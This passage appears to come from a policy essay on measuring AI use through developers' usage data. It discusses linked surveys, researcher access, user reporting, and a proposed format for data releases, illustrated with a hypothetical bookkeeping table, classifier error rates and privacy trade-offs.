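Anthropic ran a survey linked to usage data, sampling up to 20 sessions from each respondent. Managers made up 23% of respondents, far above management's share of sessions, and Anthropic suggests that they use Claude for work other than managing. Use by managers could therefore rise without changing the management category. Surveying the same people again would show whether their habits had changed, and asking what they had tried and abandoned would capture attempts that don't appear in successful sessions.

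*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, discussed researcher access to AI usage data about 18 months before Anthropic began its pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR. METR's proposal overlapped with Anthropic's own study of Claude Code, which Anthropic considered useful because METR could examine similar data and reach its own conclusions. For tracking capabilities, repeating the same study after each major release would be more useful than asking a new question each time.

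Users could also report their experiences with deployed AI directly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recommends building systems that collect these reports and look for patterns across them. An accountant could report an error found months after the conversation, which a classifier reading the transcript would have missed. People with complaints may be more likely to report, so the number of reports would be a poor measure of how often the AI succeeds, but several similar reports could suggest what to test.

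### A better data release

A more useful release would let outsiders separate the causes of a change themselves. For each domain, it could contain an entry like this hypothetical one for bookkeeping:

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Share, with the classifier in use that month | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| Share, with March's classifier | 0.50% | 0.70% |
| Share among accounts active in both months, with March's classifier | 0.50% | 0.60% |
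| Median task length, same accounts | 1.0 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Verified success, same accounts | 40% | 42% |
| Requests blocked or sent to a weaker model | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The classifier accounts for 0.1 points of the 0.3-point rise, changes in who was using the product for about another 0.1, and people who used it in both months for the last 0.1. Those people also brought longer tasks and succeeded at least as often. That would be a good reason to commission a test, even though the rise among them was only a third of the headline figure. The entry should also include figures for the same months of the previous year.

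The developer should also publish an index of total requests in each domain across all its products, with a base month set to 100. Results for different models in the same weeks would help separate the effect of better models from that of more skilled users. Running last year's model on a sample of this year's requests, with users' consent, would also help. A dated list of launches, price changes, filters and advertising campaigns would take little work to prepare.

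Sharing a classification scheme would make companies easier to compare, but using broad categories solves only part of the problem. Bick and colleagues found that the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's task shares rose from 0.38 with 332 categories to 0.72 with 37 and 0.94 with nine. The correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's stayed low, at 0.08, 0.17 and 0.04 respectively. Nine categories are also far too few to track something as specific as bookkeeping. Bick and colleagues suggest classifying chats by basic activity, such as writing or analysing data, because a transcript often lacks the context to show which occupation the work is for. A company releasing usage data could classify every conversation this way and use linked surveys to add occupations for a smaller group.

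Developers would need to publish the classifier's instructions and its error rate for each category, because overall accuracy can hide large errors in a small category. They would need to measure those error rates on conversations that users have agreed to let outsiders read.

Following the same accounts makes privacy harder to protect, because a sequence of unusual activities can identify someone even when each activity alone would not. Developers could publish only group averages, replace the group regularly and combine several months of data for small domains. Combining months makes the figures more precise but less timely. A domain with 100 sampled conversations a month would have 300 after three months, which would cut the standard error of a 50% success rate from five points to about three. But an advance in the third month would raise the three-month average by at most a third of its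 size. For such a domain, an evaluator with any other reason for concern should run the test without waiting for the usage data.
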